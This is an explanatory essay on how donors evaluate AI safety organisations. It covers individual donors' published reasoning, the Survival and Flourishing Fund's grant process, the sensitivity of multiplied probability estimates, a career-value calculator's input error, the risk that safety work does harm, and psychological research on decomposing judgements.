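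The evaluation produced a map of the field and a shortlist, but no cost-effectiveness estimates for any group. The evaluator expected that 100 hours of work would have led to quite different conclusions, so the attempt is weak evidence of what a well-staffed evaluator could do. One proposed remedy was to let experts respond to funding appeals with short verdicts such as "Right idea, wrong team". This would give donors more perspectives to weigh, which is closer to cluster thinking than to GiveWell's calculations.

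### Two donors who explain their choices

Michael Dickens and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz have both published long accounts of where they think money should go. In 2024 Dickens reviewed 28 organisations, most of them working on AI policy, and spent no more than an hour or two on each. He attached probabilities to many of his general beliefs, such as 80% that policy work is more promising than technical research. He also built a rough model to compare the two. His median guesses were that solving the problem of controlling advanced AI would cost $100 billion and that the world would spend $1 billion. Both figures were so uncertain that more research money still had some chance of determining whether the problem was solved. With his inputs, policy work was about three times as cost-effective as research. Somewhat more pessimistic inputs raised the ratio above 1,000, and it fell below 1 if there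 was close to an even chance of solving the problem without government action.

Numbers played a much smaller part in his choice between organisations. He looked at whether a group openly said that AI might cause extinction, whether its proposals were specific, and whether it needed money. He gave some weight to liking the "vibes" of the leaders of PauseAI, a protest movement that wants to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. He knew people at Palisade Research, one of his top five groups, and tried to correct for the bias. He planned to give away $40,000, and $30,000 of it went to PauseAI's American branch.

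A year later, he planned to give the same branch $40,000, as *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025) explains. He put the risk of extinction from AI at around 50%, but said he had no strong argument for his belief that campaigning for a pause was the least bad plan. "It just seems true to me," he wrote. But his cost-effectiveness estimate for campaigns that get people to write to politicians made him think PauseAI US's letter-writing might be its most important activity. He had also reviewed studies of protests and become more confident that peaceful ones help, although the good evidence came from nationwide protests, not small ones. He set AI safety videos aside because he didn't know how to evaluate them, despite the published ranking of YouTube channels.

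Dickens gave MIRI, which now campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, a "stable preference bonus" because he had liked the organisation for ten years. This fits Karnofsky's idea of robustness, since a view that has lasted ten years will probably last longer. But a stable opinion can be wrong, and a donor who rarely learns what a group has achieved has little reason to change it.

In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) relied less on numbers. He had advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund in three grant rounds, and wrote that there was never enough time to investigate every promising application, so he had to use heuristics. He gave each organisation a high, medium or low confidence rating rather than a precise rank. High confidence means he knows enough to be sure the group is at least a good choice. It is not a probability that the group's work will succeed, and even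 low confidence is meant as praise. The only figures he gave consistently were rough bands for how much money a group could use (less than $250,000, up to $2 million, or more).

Mowshowitz's reasons are mostly about people and what they have already done. He especially liked the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop, because he had taken part in its war game and because its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, had apparently given up most of his wealth to be free to criticise OpenAI. His first choice was Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and a conference venue. He disclosed that he had long-standing relationships with the people there and sat on the board of an organisation with ties to it. Dickens also liked Lightcone but ranked it below his favourite policy groups. In a calculation with made-up numbers, he valued each of ten kinds of AI safety work at 1 point and supposed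 that Lightcone made them all 20% better, which is worth 2 points in total. He gave well-directed policy work 5. The two men may agree about how well Lightcone does its work but differ over how much policy work can achieve.

Mowshowitz rejects the idea that donors must choose by a formula, and objects to asking only what the next dollar will do. If donors ask only that, a group that protects its most valuable project will seem to need money only for less important things, while a group that lets its best project run short will look like a bargain, so donors will reward bad management. He would also give people who have done exceptional work more money than their next project seems to justify. These concerns about incentives are reasonable, but they apply most to large or regular funders, because a single gift of $1,000 will hardly change how a group manages its budget.

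He advises individual donors to fund work they know first-hand. If a good opportunity is easy for everyone to assess, large funders have probably funded it already, and the well-documented groups that still need money may be ones that others have assessed and rejected. A donor who knows why the large funders missed a project has an advantage. First-hand knowledge also provides evidence that doesn't come from the same few grantmakers.

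### How funds combine judgements

The Survival and Flourishing Fund asks its advisers for numbers but not for chains of conditional probabilities. According to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), each of twelve recommenders specified a function for every application, giving the value of each further dollar to that group. They then discussed the applications and revised their functions. Jaan Tallinn, who provided the money, specified similar functions for how much to defer to each recommender, and could adjust the final amounts. A recommender could arrive at a value by multiplying probabilities or by instinct, and the function would not show which.

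*Introducing Lightcone Commons* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that recommenders take turns giving money to whichever remaining opportunity they value most, so the method doesn't simply average their opinions. Suppose three recommenders have $100,000 each. One values every dollar for group X at 10 and the others value it at 0, while all three value every dollar for group Y at 4. X averages 3.3 and Y averages 4, so a fund that used averages would give all $300,000 to Y. If the recommenders take turns, X gets $100,000 from its one supporter and Y gets $200,000.

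This limits extreme claims differently from cluster thinking. If a supporter of group X values it at 10 million instead of 10, X still gets only the supporter's $100,000. But X doesn't need support from a second perspective, which a cluster thinker would usually want. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) states that the process generally favours grants that at least one recommender is excited about, and that the results do not reflect the group's average opinion. This approach makes sense for a fund that supports dozens of projects and hopes a few will be outstanding, but it makes a grant weaker evidence of expert agreement than a donor might suppose.

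MIRI's grants show how much can depend on a few people. In 2025 the fund recommended about $1.6 million for MIRI, most of it as a promise to match other donations. Three recommenders in one track accounted for 97% of this, and the six in the main track for only $46,000. The total was about thirty times the previous year's $54,000, but the increase doesn't measure random error, because some of the recommenders had changed and MIRI had turned to campaigning. The fund does add a simulated recommender that averages all the recommenders, and this accounted for $3.6 million of the $34.3 million recommended in 2025.

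The method is spreading. Lightcone Commons, a platform launched in 2026 for people who give away at least $100,000 a year, uses it and planned to distribute about $20 million in its first round. Mowshowitz, one of the evaluators, thinks people could game the rules to some extent, but that it would be obvious if they did.

Less is public about how the other large funders decide. Longview Philanthropy uses cost-effectiveness estimates and says its method differs somewhat from GiveWell's, but *‘GiveWell for AI Safety’* found only three featured AI grants from which to work out Longview's reasoning. Open Philanthropy had published its criteria but little about how it applied them. Its explanation for founding the Center for Security and Emerging Technology with $55 million in 2019 gives some idea of its approach. It worried that drawing attention to AI and security might lead to premature regulation.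 Without putting a probability on that harm, it relied on its judgement that the people at the centre shared its caution and were well placed to communicate carefully.

### Can anyone check a judgement?

People who favour explicit numbers object that unstated judgement hides the guesses that a chain of conditional probabilities would show, so nobody can check years later whether a donor's guesses tend to be good. It also hurts applicants. The director of the Center for AI Policy, which Open Philanthropy had declined to fund, claimed not to know what criteria or measurements the funder was using.

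Karnofsky agrees that sequence thinking is more transparent, but warns against confusing transparency with rationality. An experienced person who gives one unconvincing reason for a decision may have weighed many other observations that they can't easily list. Sequence thinking also depends on intuition, because somebody has to guess the most important inputs, and people can often use it to reach whatever conclusion they want. He doubts that people's intuitions about the value of space colonisation are better than their intuitions about which charity to support.

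This is a good reply to the claim that chains are free of intuition. But it doesn't help an outsider decide whose judgement to trust, since a wise grantmaker and a careless one can both say that their reasons are hard to put into words. Forecasts attached to grants could help, if they are about events that will show within a few years whether the forecasts were right. Mowshowitz's confidence levels aren't tied to such events, and neither are many of Dickens's percentages, such as his 55% that the world would be better off without the Horizon Institute, which places people in government jobs.

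Donors who explain their judgements can still revise them in response to criticism, even without numbers. Karnofsky advises people arguing with a cluster thinker to look for independent evidence that points the same way, even after both sides accept a best guess, because this makes the conclusion more robust. In a 2024 article, Dickens opposed working with AI companies and listed cases where it had gone badly. A commenter pointed out that he had not looked for cases where people did good by gaining influence inside a system, and Dickens said this had made him more uncertain.

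A published model may not be the basis for the decision it supports. Dickens disclosed that he had decided to donate to AI policy before he built his model. If the model had favoured a different choice, he would first have changed the model, and would have changed his mind only if he found no reasonable way to make it fit. The model is therefore weak evidence that he was right. It is still useful, because a reader who thinks there is an even chance of solving the problem without government action can see that Dickens's reasoning would then favour research.

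## How much a single step can change the result

Dickens's model put policy work ahead of research by a factor of three, but other plausible inputs raised the ratio above 1,000 or lowered it below 1. Such swings are common in chains of rough guesses, and simple mathematics shows which steps cause them.

In a chain that only multiplies, every step has an elasticity of one, meaning that raising it by 10% raises the result by 10%, whether the step is a 50% chance or a 1% chance. The steps that matter most are therefore those with the least certain estimates, which are usually the small ones. An estimate of 0.8, like the first two in Salamon's chain, can't be far too low, but an estimate of 0.01 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

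Elasticities can be much higher when a step is the difference between two guesses. Group B in the first section raises its law's chance of passing from 20% to 21%, a difference of one percentage point. If a donor guesses the two chances separately and raises the higher one by 1%, to 21.21%, the difference grows by 21%, to 1.21 points, so the elasticity is 21. An error of one percentage point in either guess can double the group's estimated impact or reduce it to zero, so it may be safer to estimate the difference directly.

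### Adding up the uncertainty

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its steps. If the errors in the steps are independent, the variances of these logarithms add. Suppose a chain has five steps, and measure their errors in powers of ten. Four steps have a standard deviation of 0.2, which is a typical error of a factor of 1.6, and the fifth has a standard deviation of 1.0, a factor of ten. The variance of the result is

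4 × 0.2² + 1.0² = 0.16 + 1 = 1.16

The fifth step contributes 1 / 1.16, or 86%, of the variance. The standard deviation of the result is the square root of 1.16, about 1.08, so the result is typically wrong by a factor of 12. Further research would reduce this error by very different amounts depending on the step:

| What the donor finds out | Typical error in the result |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | factor of 12 |
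| The exact values of the four better-known steps | factor of 10 |
| The uncertain step to within a factor of about three | factor of 4.4 |
| The exact value of the uncertain step | factor of 2.5 |

A donor who spends a month refining the four better-known steps barely improves the overall estimate, even though those steps are tempting to work on because they have data. The standard deviations are themselves guesses, so the table is only a rough guide to which steps are most worth researching.

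### Where group B's lead disappears

A break-even value is the value of a step at which two options come out equal. In the invented example, group B's policy work achieves 30 microdooms per $1 million and group A's research achieves 15. Because every step has an elasticity of one, halving any of B's own steps removes its lead, and so does doubling any of A's:

| Step | Estimate | Break-even value |
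|---|---|---|
| B: political opening comes | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| B: law passes because of the group | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| B: regulator enforces the law | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B: share of the risk removed | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| A: agenda is relevant | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| A: research works | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| A: developers adopt the method | 0.5 | 1 |
| A: share of the risk removed | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The 20% chance that AI is dangerous has no break-even value because it cancels when the groups are compared. For each of the other steps, a donor only has to judge whether the true probability is above or below the break-even value, which is easier than estimating it exactly. If only the adoption estimate changed, developers would have to be certain to adopt group A's method to close the gap, so doubts about adoption can't reverse the ranking by themselves.

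The 1% chance of getting the law passed is much more fragile, because hardly anyone can tell a 1% chance from a 0.5% chance. Suppose the donor's error in this step has a standard deviation of half a power of ten, roughly a factor of three, and all the other steps are exactly right. Then there is a 27% chance that the true value is below 0.5% and group A is the better choice. If the standard deviation is a factor of ten, that chance rises to 38%.

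Small errors can also close the gap if they all favour the same group. If the donor has set each of A's four steps about 9% too low and each of B's about 9% too high, the groups are equal. Eight independent errors would rarely all favour one group, but the errors of a donor who prefers policy work easily could.

### Errors that move together

Correlated errors add a term to the variance of the result for every pair of steps, equal to twice the correlation times the two standard deviations. Suppose five steps each have a typical error of a factor of two, which is a standard deviation of 0.3 in base-10 logarithms. If the errors are independent, the result is typically wrong by a factor of 4.7. If every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the typical error is a factor of about 15. If the errors are perfectly correlated, as when somebody overrates every step by the same factor, it is a factor of 32.

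Comparisons between groups are more accurate when the errors in their estimates are positively correlated. If the estimates for two groups each have a standard deviation of 0.8 orders of magnitude and independent errors, the ratio between them is typically wrong by a factor of 13 or 14. With a correlation of 0.75, the typical error falls to a factor of 3.7, because the estimates share much of their error and the shared part cancels in the ratio. It therefore helps if one person estimates both groups using the same method, since even careful estimates by different people may rank the groups poorly.

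### A 33-fold error in a career calculator

A recent calculation shows how easily one wrong step can go unnoticed. In April 2026 Hazem Hassan, a first-year university student, published *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, with a calculator that converts a career into donations to GiveWell's charities. Its main inputs were:

- a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe
- a 5% reduction in that risk each time the total amount of safety research doubles
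- 1.7 researcher-years of work, adjusted for quality, out of about 15,000 for the whole field
- 30% for the part of the work that nobody else would have done
- about 90 billion people at stake, including future generations

The calculator gave a value of $13.6 million for the career. To do as much good by donating, the student would have to give $5.1 million a year until advanced AI arrives.

Hassan attributed the 0.75% to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record. On 18 May, forty days after publication, one of its members pointed out that the group's published figure was 25%, and that 0.75% was below even the lowest individual forecast. Hassan no longer knew where the number came from. He had used the AI model Claude to find sources and had probably not checked this one. According to the post, he had tested nearly every input, and its spreadsheet listed 22 sources. Earlier commenters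 had raised several objections but had not questioned the 0.75%, perhaps because it lay between two other forecasts in the post, 0.38% and 3%.

The correction multiplies the result by 33, to about $170 million a year. The chance of catastrophe also slightly lowers the value of the health donation used for comparison, since a child saved from malaria may die in the catastrophe. With Hassan's other inputs, that value falls from 74.2% to 73.7% of the donation's face value.

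The mistake did not change Hassan's conclusion, because someone who can't give away $5 million a year can't give away $170 million either. An error of the same size in the other direction would have mattered, because the true figure would then have been about $150,000 a year. Hassan's alternative was to start a company and donate the profits, and a successful founder could give that much. The error also does not affect a choice between two AI safety jobs that address the same risk.

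The Samotsvety member also found that Hassan had dated the group's forecast of when advanced AI will arrive to January 2026 instead of January 2023. A change in the arrival date changes research output more than proportionally to career length, because the calculator gives less weight to a researcher's early years. It counts a new researcher as 0.3 of an average one for two years, 0.7 for the next two and 0.8 after that, so 3.6 years of work come to 1.7 researcher-years. If AI arrives two years later, the career is 56% longer but yields 91% more research. If AI arrives two years earlier, the career yields 72% less.

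Hassan also tested two inputs. Lowering the chance of catastrophe to 0.38% should reduce the $5.1 million to about $2.6 million, which is close to the post's $2.5 million. But for reducing the effect of each doubling from 5% to 3%, the post gives $1 million when the correct figure is about $3.1 million. Even both changes together would lower the result only to about $1.5 million. The error makes this step seem far more important than it is. A quick check that the result changes in proportion to the step would catch such errors.

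The number of people at stake also has a large effect on the result. Hassan assumed 3.3 billion births per generation and a 2% chance in each generation that something other than AI ends humanity, which gives 165 billion future people. Halving this because a catastrophe might not be permanent, then adding the 8 billion people alive now, gives about 90 billion. Counting only people alive now lowers the threshold from $5.1 million to about $450,000 a year.

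Because the steps are multiplied together, one very low value or three moderately low ones are enough to reject a career in AI safety, though Hassan argued that a reader would need to hold many sceptical beliefs at once. His threshold falls to about $52,000 a year if the chance of catastrophe is 0.38%, the reduction per doubling is 1%, and the chance of making a difference that nobody else would make is 3%. He now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply. The Samotsvety member thought the other inputs looked about right, and had made an independent estimate close to the corrected result.

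### From 40 years of life to a million

A rough estimate that appeared on LessWrong in the same month gives two answers to a similar question. On its pessimistic inputs, one year of AI safety work saves about 40 years of life. On its middle inputs, it saves about a million. The ratio between them is 24,000, which is the product of the ratios of the individual steps:

| Step | Pessimistic | Middle | Effect on the result |
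|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life lost in an extinction | 83 billion | 500 billion | × 6 |
| Chance that the field's research helps | 1% | 50% | × 50 |
| Reduction in risk if it helps | 1% | 5% | × 5 |
| Number of researchers | 10,000 | 2,500 | × 4 |
| Years each researcher works | 20 | 5 | × 4 |

On a logarithmic scale, the chance that the research helps accounts for 39% of the gap, and for 55% together with the size of the reduction. These two steps are pure guesses, whereas most of the first row comes from population statistics and assumptions about when extinction would happen. By the estimate's own conversion, a year of research is worth about as much as a £2,500 donation to a health charity under the pessimistic figure, and a £62.5 million donation under the middle figure.

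The pessimistic answer, 24,000 times lower than the middle estimate, is more extreme than any of its inputs because it makes all five unfavourable at once. If the true value of each input has only a 5% chance of being less favourable than the pessimistic one, and the errors are independent and lognormal, the result has a 5% chance of being more than about 150 times lower than the middle estimate, or below roughly 6,800 years of life per year of work. Under these assumptions, uncertainty about the chance that the research helps contributes 61% of the variance. The errors are probably not independent, because a longer wait for dangerous AI would allow the field to grow and its researchers to work for longer, and the realistic range is wider than this.

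The calculation multiplies the years of life lost in an extinction by the reduction in risk, with no separate step for how likely extinction is. This is correct if the 1% and 5% are percentage points. If they are shares of an existing risk of 10%, both answers are ten times too high. The ratio between them is 24,000 in either case, so comparing them wouldn't reveal the missing step.

### Work that may do harm

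Neither estimate includes the possibility that AI safety work makes things worse. The person behind the LessWrong estimate expected some researchers' work to be harmful, but noted that everyone disagrees about whose. Dickens told Hassan that the possibility of harm was the biggest omission from the calculator. He believes that much past safety research made AI easier to sell, which sped up its development. He also suspects that work on current models draws people away from research that superhuman AI will require. Yudkowsky thought the whole difficulty was getting the sign of the effect right, since even useless work does harm by taking up attention. Better control over AI systems can also help an owner who wants to misuse them.

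A chance of harm behaves differently from the other steps. If work does an amount of good G with probability p and an equal amount of harm otherwise, its expected value is

p × G − (1 − p) × G = (2p − 1) × G

The value is 0.4 × G at p = 0.70 and 0.1 × G at p = 0.55, so lowering the probability by 15 percentage points removes three quarters of it. The elasticity is 3.5 at 0.70 and 11 at 0.55. The value is negative when p is below 0.5. No other step in the two invented chains can make the result negative, because lowering a probability or a share of risk in those steps only brings it closer to zero.

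The size of the possible harm matters as much as its probability. If the harm is H instead of G, the work is worth doing only if p is above H / (G + H). If the harm is twice the benefit, p must exceed two thirds, and a group with p = 0.70 has an expected value of only 0.1 × G. A donor who is fairly confident that a group does more good than harm should also ask how bad its failures could be.

Hassan asked Dickens whether the calculator should include a 10% chance that safety work raises the risk by as much as it would otherwise reduce it. Including it would lower the result by only a fifth. Dickens wasn't sure, but he thought it more important for newcomers to work out why safety research has done harm and how they will avoid repeating it. This is good advice because an argument about how a particular project could backfire may change p a lot, while a general 10% allowance treats all projects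 alike.

The research organisation Rethink Priorities included possible harm in a 2023 model that Dickens helped to build. The model compares global health, animal welfare and work on existential risks. Users supply a range for each input, and the software runs 150,000 simulations in which a project may help, have no effect or do harm. In a comment under Hassan's post, Mo Putera listed the model's default settings for a small project on AI misalignment as a 96.4% chance of no effect and, if there is an effect, a 70% chance that it is good. The chance of doing good is therefore 2.5% and the chance of doing harm is 1.1%.

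How much the sign matters depends largely on an apparently minor assumption about the size of the harm. If the harm is as large as the benefit, the expected value is 0.036 × 0.4, or 1.44% of the benefit of a success. The model's default harm is smaller. Putera gave the increase in extinction risk after a bad outcome as 30%, which a user's notes on the model's larger AI project explain as 30% of the size of the benefit, not of the total risk. If the small project works the same way, its expected value is 2.2% of the benefit. Lowering the 70% to 55% then reduces the expected value by only a third instead of three quarters, and the project remains worthwhile as long as p is above 23%.

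These defaults are placeholders. Staff at Rethink Priorities told one commenter to put "very little trust" in them, because they couldn't agree on values and had decided not to endorse any. Another user asked why the model gave an AI project costing billions of dollars a higher chance of no effect (97.3%) than the small project. One staff member agreed that this looked wrong, but another defended giving the large project a low chance of having an effect, because money alone may not solve the technical problems or get solutions adopted. A donor can borrow the model's structure, but its 70% figure isn't a finding about AI safety.

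Rethink Priorities also treated the inputs as independent, and warned that correlations it had left out might be decisive. For example, if projects are more likely to backfire in futures where humanity spreads quickly through space, work to reduce existential risk could have a hugely negative expected value. Suppose half of all futures have a value of 1 and the other half have a value of 100, and a project has a 70% chance overall of helping and a 30% chance of doing equal harm. If the chance of helping is the same in every future, the expected value is 0.4 × 50.5, or about 20. If it is 95% in the low-value futures and 45% in the high-value ones, the average is still 70%, but the expected value is about −4.6.

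Rethink Priorities launched a fund in May 2026 that uses a newer model to divide donations among causes. Its staff have described how the model reacts to two inputs, one of which is a 40% reduction in the value of work unrelated to AI, in case AI makes that work pointless. A researcher chose the 40% figure after informally asking several people. Raising it to 90% makes that work one-sixth as valuable as before, but sends little extra money to AI safety. The model combines fourteen moral outlooks and accounts for diminishing returns and attitudes to risk, so it is far from a simple multiplication of its inputs.

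The second input, the weight on effects more than 500 years away, has much more influence. Any weight clearly above zero can change the model's results sharply, although some of its fourteen outlooks exclude the distant future, which limits the effect. Even a weight of 1% can lead a very risk-averse donor to avoid some funds that work on global catastrophes, because those funds might raise existential risk. The only way to find out which inputs matter in a model like this is to change them one at a time and compare the results.

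### Which average to use

In an uncertain chain, the mean can be far higher than the median, and this gap favoured the speculative charity in an earlier example. If the errors in the five-step example above are lognormal, the mean of the result is about 22 times its median. The one uncertain step contributes a factor of 14, and the other four together contribute a factor of 1.5.

If the uncertain step is a probability, part of that gap comes from impossible values. With a median of 0.01 and a typical error of a factor of ten, about 2% of the distribution lies above 1. Replacing those values with 1 lowers the mean of the step from 14% to about 8%. The top few per cent of a distribution can therefore determine much of the expected value. In Rethink Priorities' simulations, too, results too rare and extreme to fit on the charts accounted for a large part of some projects' expected value.

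Rare outcomes also make simulations unstable. In the model's description, as quoted by one user, the small AI project reduces existential risk by between 1 and 55 in a million. At the top of that range, the project would decide whether humanity survived in only about eight of 150,000 simulations. If the range applies only to the 3.6% of simulations in which the project has any effect, there would usually be none. With a long future at stake, the expected value switched between positive and negative from one run of the model to the next, and became stable only after billions of simulations.

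*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay written for a contest run by the grantmaker Future Fund, shows how much the choice of average can matter. It asked 42 people who follow AI risk for the probability of each of the six steps in a chain based on Carlsmith's, from the invention of advanced AI to a catastrophe with AI out of human control. The average answers ranged from 57% to 97%, and their product is 18.7%. Asked directly for the overall risk, the same people gave an average of 23.2%.

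The author then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked one person's answer to each question at random and multiplied the six answers. The geometric mean of the results was 1.6%. About half of the simulations gave a risk below 3%, while around 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. High answers don't offset a low one when they are multiplied together. For example, four answers of 60% and one of 10% give 1.3%, and the result stays at 1.3% even if the sixth answer is 100%.

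The essay concludes that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, but the arithmetic mean is much higher. If the draws are independent, this mean must equal the product of the average answers, which is 18.7%. The essay puts it at perhaps 15%, and one commenter reported 9.65% for the simulated results, so something in the simulation doesn't match the survey's averages. All three figures are at least six times the geometric mean.

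The commenter objected to using the geometric mean for decisions. Suppose a gamble has either a 1% or a 49% chance of success, and the two are equally likely. It pays $80 if it succeeds and costs $20 if it fails. The overall chance of success is 25%, so the gamble gains $5 on average and is worth taking. The author's method takes the geometric mean of the odds and converts it back into a probability, which gives about 9%. Anyone who believed that figure would expect to lose $11 on average and would turn the gamble down.

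The author replied that both averages are only summaries and that the main point was the spread of possible risks. The commenter accepted that a geometric mean can be a sensible way to pool several experts' guesses about one step. If three experts say 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the geometric mean is 1 in 100, whereas the arithmetic mean is 3.7% and depends almost entirely on the highest guess. But a donor who is still uncertain after pooling the guesses should carry that uncertainty through the whole chain of steps and act on the arithmetic mean of the results, because expected impact is itself an arithmetic mean.

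Picking answers at random also combines optimists' answers with pessimists' answers, which the author acknowledged makes the method "incredibly brittle" when steps are correlated. Suppose half the people answer 90% to each of two questions and the other half answer 10%. Multiplying each person's own answers gives 81% for the first half and 1% for the second, an average of 41%. Random mixing also produces pairs of 90% and 10%, which nobody in the survey believes, and lowers the average to 25%.

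The survey is more useful for finding the step that divides people. The answers of the 14 self-described experts multiply to 29.6%, compared with 18.7% for the whole group. The essay attributes almost all of this difference to the question of whether power-seeking AI would go on to disempower humanity or people could stop it. The experts' average was 76% and the whole group's was 57%. On a logarithmic scale, that question accounts for 62% of the difference, which is less than the essay claims but far more than any other step. Most of the rest comes from the question of whether someone would deliberately order an AI to cause a catastrophe.

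The spread of possible risks matters to a donor when the fraction of the risk a group removes depends on how large the risk is. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, so the mean is 25%. A group that removes a tenth of the risk in either case lowers it by 2.5 percentage points on average, which can be calculated from the mean alone. Another group removes a fifth of the risk if it is 1%, but nothing if it is 49%, because the problem is then too hard for its methods. The fraction it removes also averages a tenth, but multiplying that by the mean risk gives 2.5 points, which is 25 times its actual average effect of 0.1 points.

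## Whether splitting a judgement into steps makes it more accurate

People who build chains of conditional probabilities assume they can judge several small questions better than one large one. Psychologists have tested this since the 1970s, mostly with questions whose answers they could look up.

### Questions with known answers

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 business students up to five questions, such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969. About half the students answered directly. The others answered smaller questions, such as what percentage of people smoked cigarettes and how many each smoker smoked a day, and the researchers combined the answers. They measured each error as a factor, so if the truth is 10, answers of 2 and 50 are both wrong by a factor of five.

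Splitting a question into steps reduced the median error in 11 of 13 comparisons and made almost no difference in the other two. On the tobacco question, 64% of direct answers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of split answers. Splitting made little difference to estimates of the number of American families, which students already knew fairly well. It helped most with the hardest question, which asked how many postcards Philadelphia's high-school students had sent in for a radio contest. The median error on that question fell from a factor of 831 to 148 in one group of students and from 351 to 185 in another, but the split answers were still too inaccurate to be useful.

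In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), MacGregor and Armstrong expected splitting to help only with quantities that are both very large and very uncertain, because people have poor intuitions about such numbers. They recruited 280 people through a university newspaper and randomly assigned them direct or split versions of ten problems. In the table, the error is the typical factor by which people were wrong, and the spread is the upper quartile of their guesses divided by the lower quartile.

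| Quantity | Error, direct | Error, split | Spread, direct | Spread, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Number of US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 47 | 10 | 140 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 10 | 20 | 42 | 55 |
| Area of the US | 34 | 1.7 | 200 | 2.3 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11 | 23 | 71 |
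| Athletic shoes made per year | 20 | 16 | 100 | 12 |
| Car accidents per year | 93 | 1.9 | 15 | 52 |
| Men's trousers made per year | 17 | 10 | 100 | 29 |
| World wheat harvest | 46 | 6.9 | 2,000 | 7.8 |

Splitting reduced the error for five of the six large quantities, although the gains for shoes and trousers could be due to chance. It increased the error for three of the four small ones. Uncertainty alone is not enough to make splitting worthwhile. People were very unsure how many Argentines moved to the United States, but their guesses about each part of that question varied as much as their guesses about the whole, and multiplying the parts made their estimates much less accurate. In a later handbook chapter, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, MacGregor advises people to split a judgement only if they can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently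 than the whole.

A donor can see how much people's estimates differ without knowing the true answer. In nine of the ten problems, the method with the smaller spread also had the smaller error. MacGregor and Armstrong recommend comparing the spreads before deciding whether to split a judgement into steps, and a donor could do this by asking ten informed people to estimate both ways. The exception was the problem about car accidents, where the middle half of the direct guesses ran from 100,000 to 1.5 million but the true figure was 24 million. AI safety donors could agree on a wrong answer in the same way.

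Splitting problems into steps made people slightly less overconfident. Those who answered directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but only 11% were. Those who split the problems expected 33% to be that close, but only 9% were.

Henrion, Fischer and Mullin (1993), in *Divide and conquer?*, found that splitting a judgement into parts did not make it more accurate. They asked participants for a range of possible values for each of several almanac quantities, with probabilities attached. Some participants judged the whole quantity, some judged parts that the experimenters had chosen, and some chose their own parts. Neither kind of splitting significantly improved people's middle estimates or made their ranges more realistic. Direct estimates tended to be too low, while those recombined from parts tended to be too high. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, these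 participants found the parts easier to estimate than the whole, so steps that feel easier do not guarantee a better result.

### Chains of conditional probabilities

These experiments all tested estimates of quantities, but most steps in an organisation's chain are probabilities. The closest test is in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability* (Wright, Saunders and Ayton, 1988). Thirty-six people with no forecasting training estimated the probabilities of real events, of some events given that others happened, and of combinations of events. The researchers then combined the first two kinds of estimate, as a chain does, and compared the results with the direct estimates of the combinations. The recombined forecasts were no better calibrated (events given a 30% chance, for example, were no closer to happening 30% of the time)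 and no better at separating events that happened from those that didn't. The researchers had expected otherwise, but concluded that people may judge a combination of events just as well directly.

A later study had a more favourable result with a different kind of splitting. Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher, in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (1996), gave 32 general knowledge questions to graduate business students. To estimate the probability of A, the students considered a related event B and judged how likely A was in each case:

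P(A) = P(B) × P(A given B) + P(not B) × P(A given not B)

This gave more accurate answers than direct judgement, and more consistent ones when the students repeated the questionnaire. *Conditioned Assessment of Subjective Probabilities* attributes the gain to smaller random errors, which makes sense because the formula takes a weighted average. Suppose the three judgements are 0.5 for B, 0.6 for A given B and 0.2 for A given not B, each with an independent error of 0.1. The result is 0.4 with an error of about 0.08, which is more precise than a direct judgement with an error of 0.1.

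This result doesn't directly support a chain that follows one route to success, because such a chain multiplies its steps without averaging anything. But a donor can use the formula within a step, for example by judging the chance that a law passes under each possible election result.

### When errors offset each other

Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer worked out the theory in *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* (1988). They derived a formula for the random error of a recombined probability from the characteristics of the component judgements, and compared it with the error of a direct judgement. A similar comparison for a simple product shows how good the steps have to be. If each of n steps has an error with standard deviation s, measured in powers of ten, and every pair of errors has correlation r, the error of the product has standard deviation

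s × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × r))

Suppose a direct guess about a group's impact is typically wrong by a factor of ten, and a donor splits it into five steps. The chain is more precise only if the typical error in each step is below these limits:

| Correlation between errors | Largest typical error per step |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | factor of 10 |
| 0 | factor of 2.8 |
| 0.5 | factor of 1.8 |
| 1 | factor of 1.6 |

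If the errors are independent, some of them offset each other, but the total error still grows with every step. Positive correlation between the errors makes the total error larger. As MacGregor and Armstrong point out, multiplying two parts that are each 20% too high gives a result that is 44% too high. If one is 20% too high and the other 20% too low, the result is only 4% too low.

When the errors in different steps are negatively correlated, the chain may be adding nothing. A donor who already believes that a group has a 1% chance of success might raise one step and then lower another to get back to 1%. The errors then offset each other, but the product only repeats the donor's direct guess. Judging each step before calculating any product avoids this.

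### How people judge several events together

People make predictable errors when they judge a whole plan at once instead of estimating each step. *On the subjective probability of compound events* (Bar-Hillel, 1973) reports experiments in which people chose between a gamble on a single event and a gamble on a series of such events. They overrated the chance that every event in a series would happen and underrated the chance that at least one would. Their judgements stayed too close to the probability of each single event. For example, a plan with ten independent steps that each work 90% of the time succeeds only about 35% of the time, even though it sounds safe.

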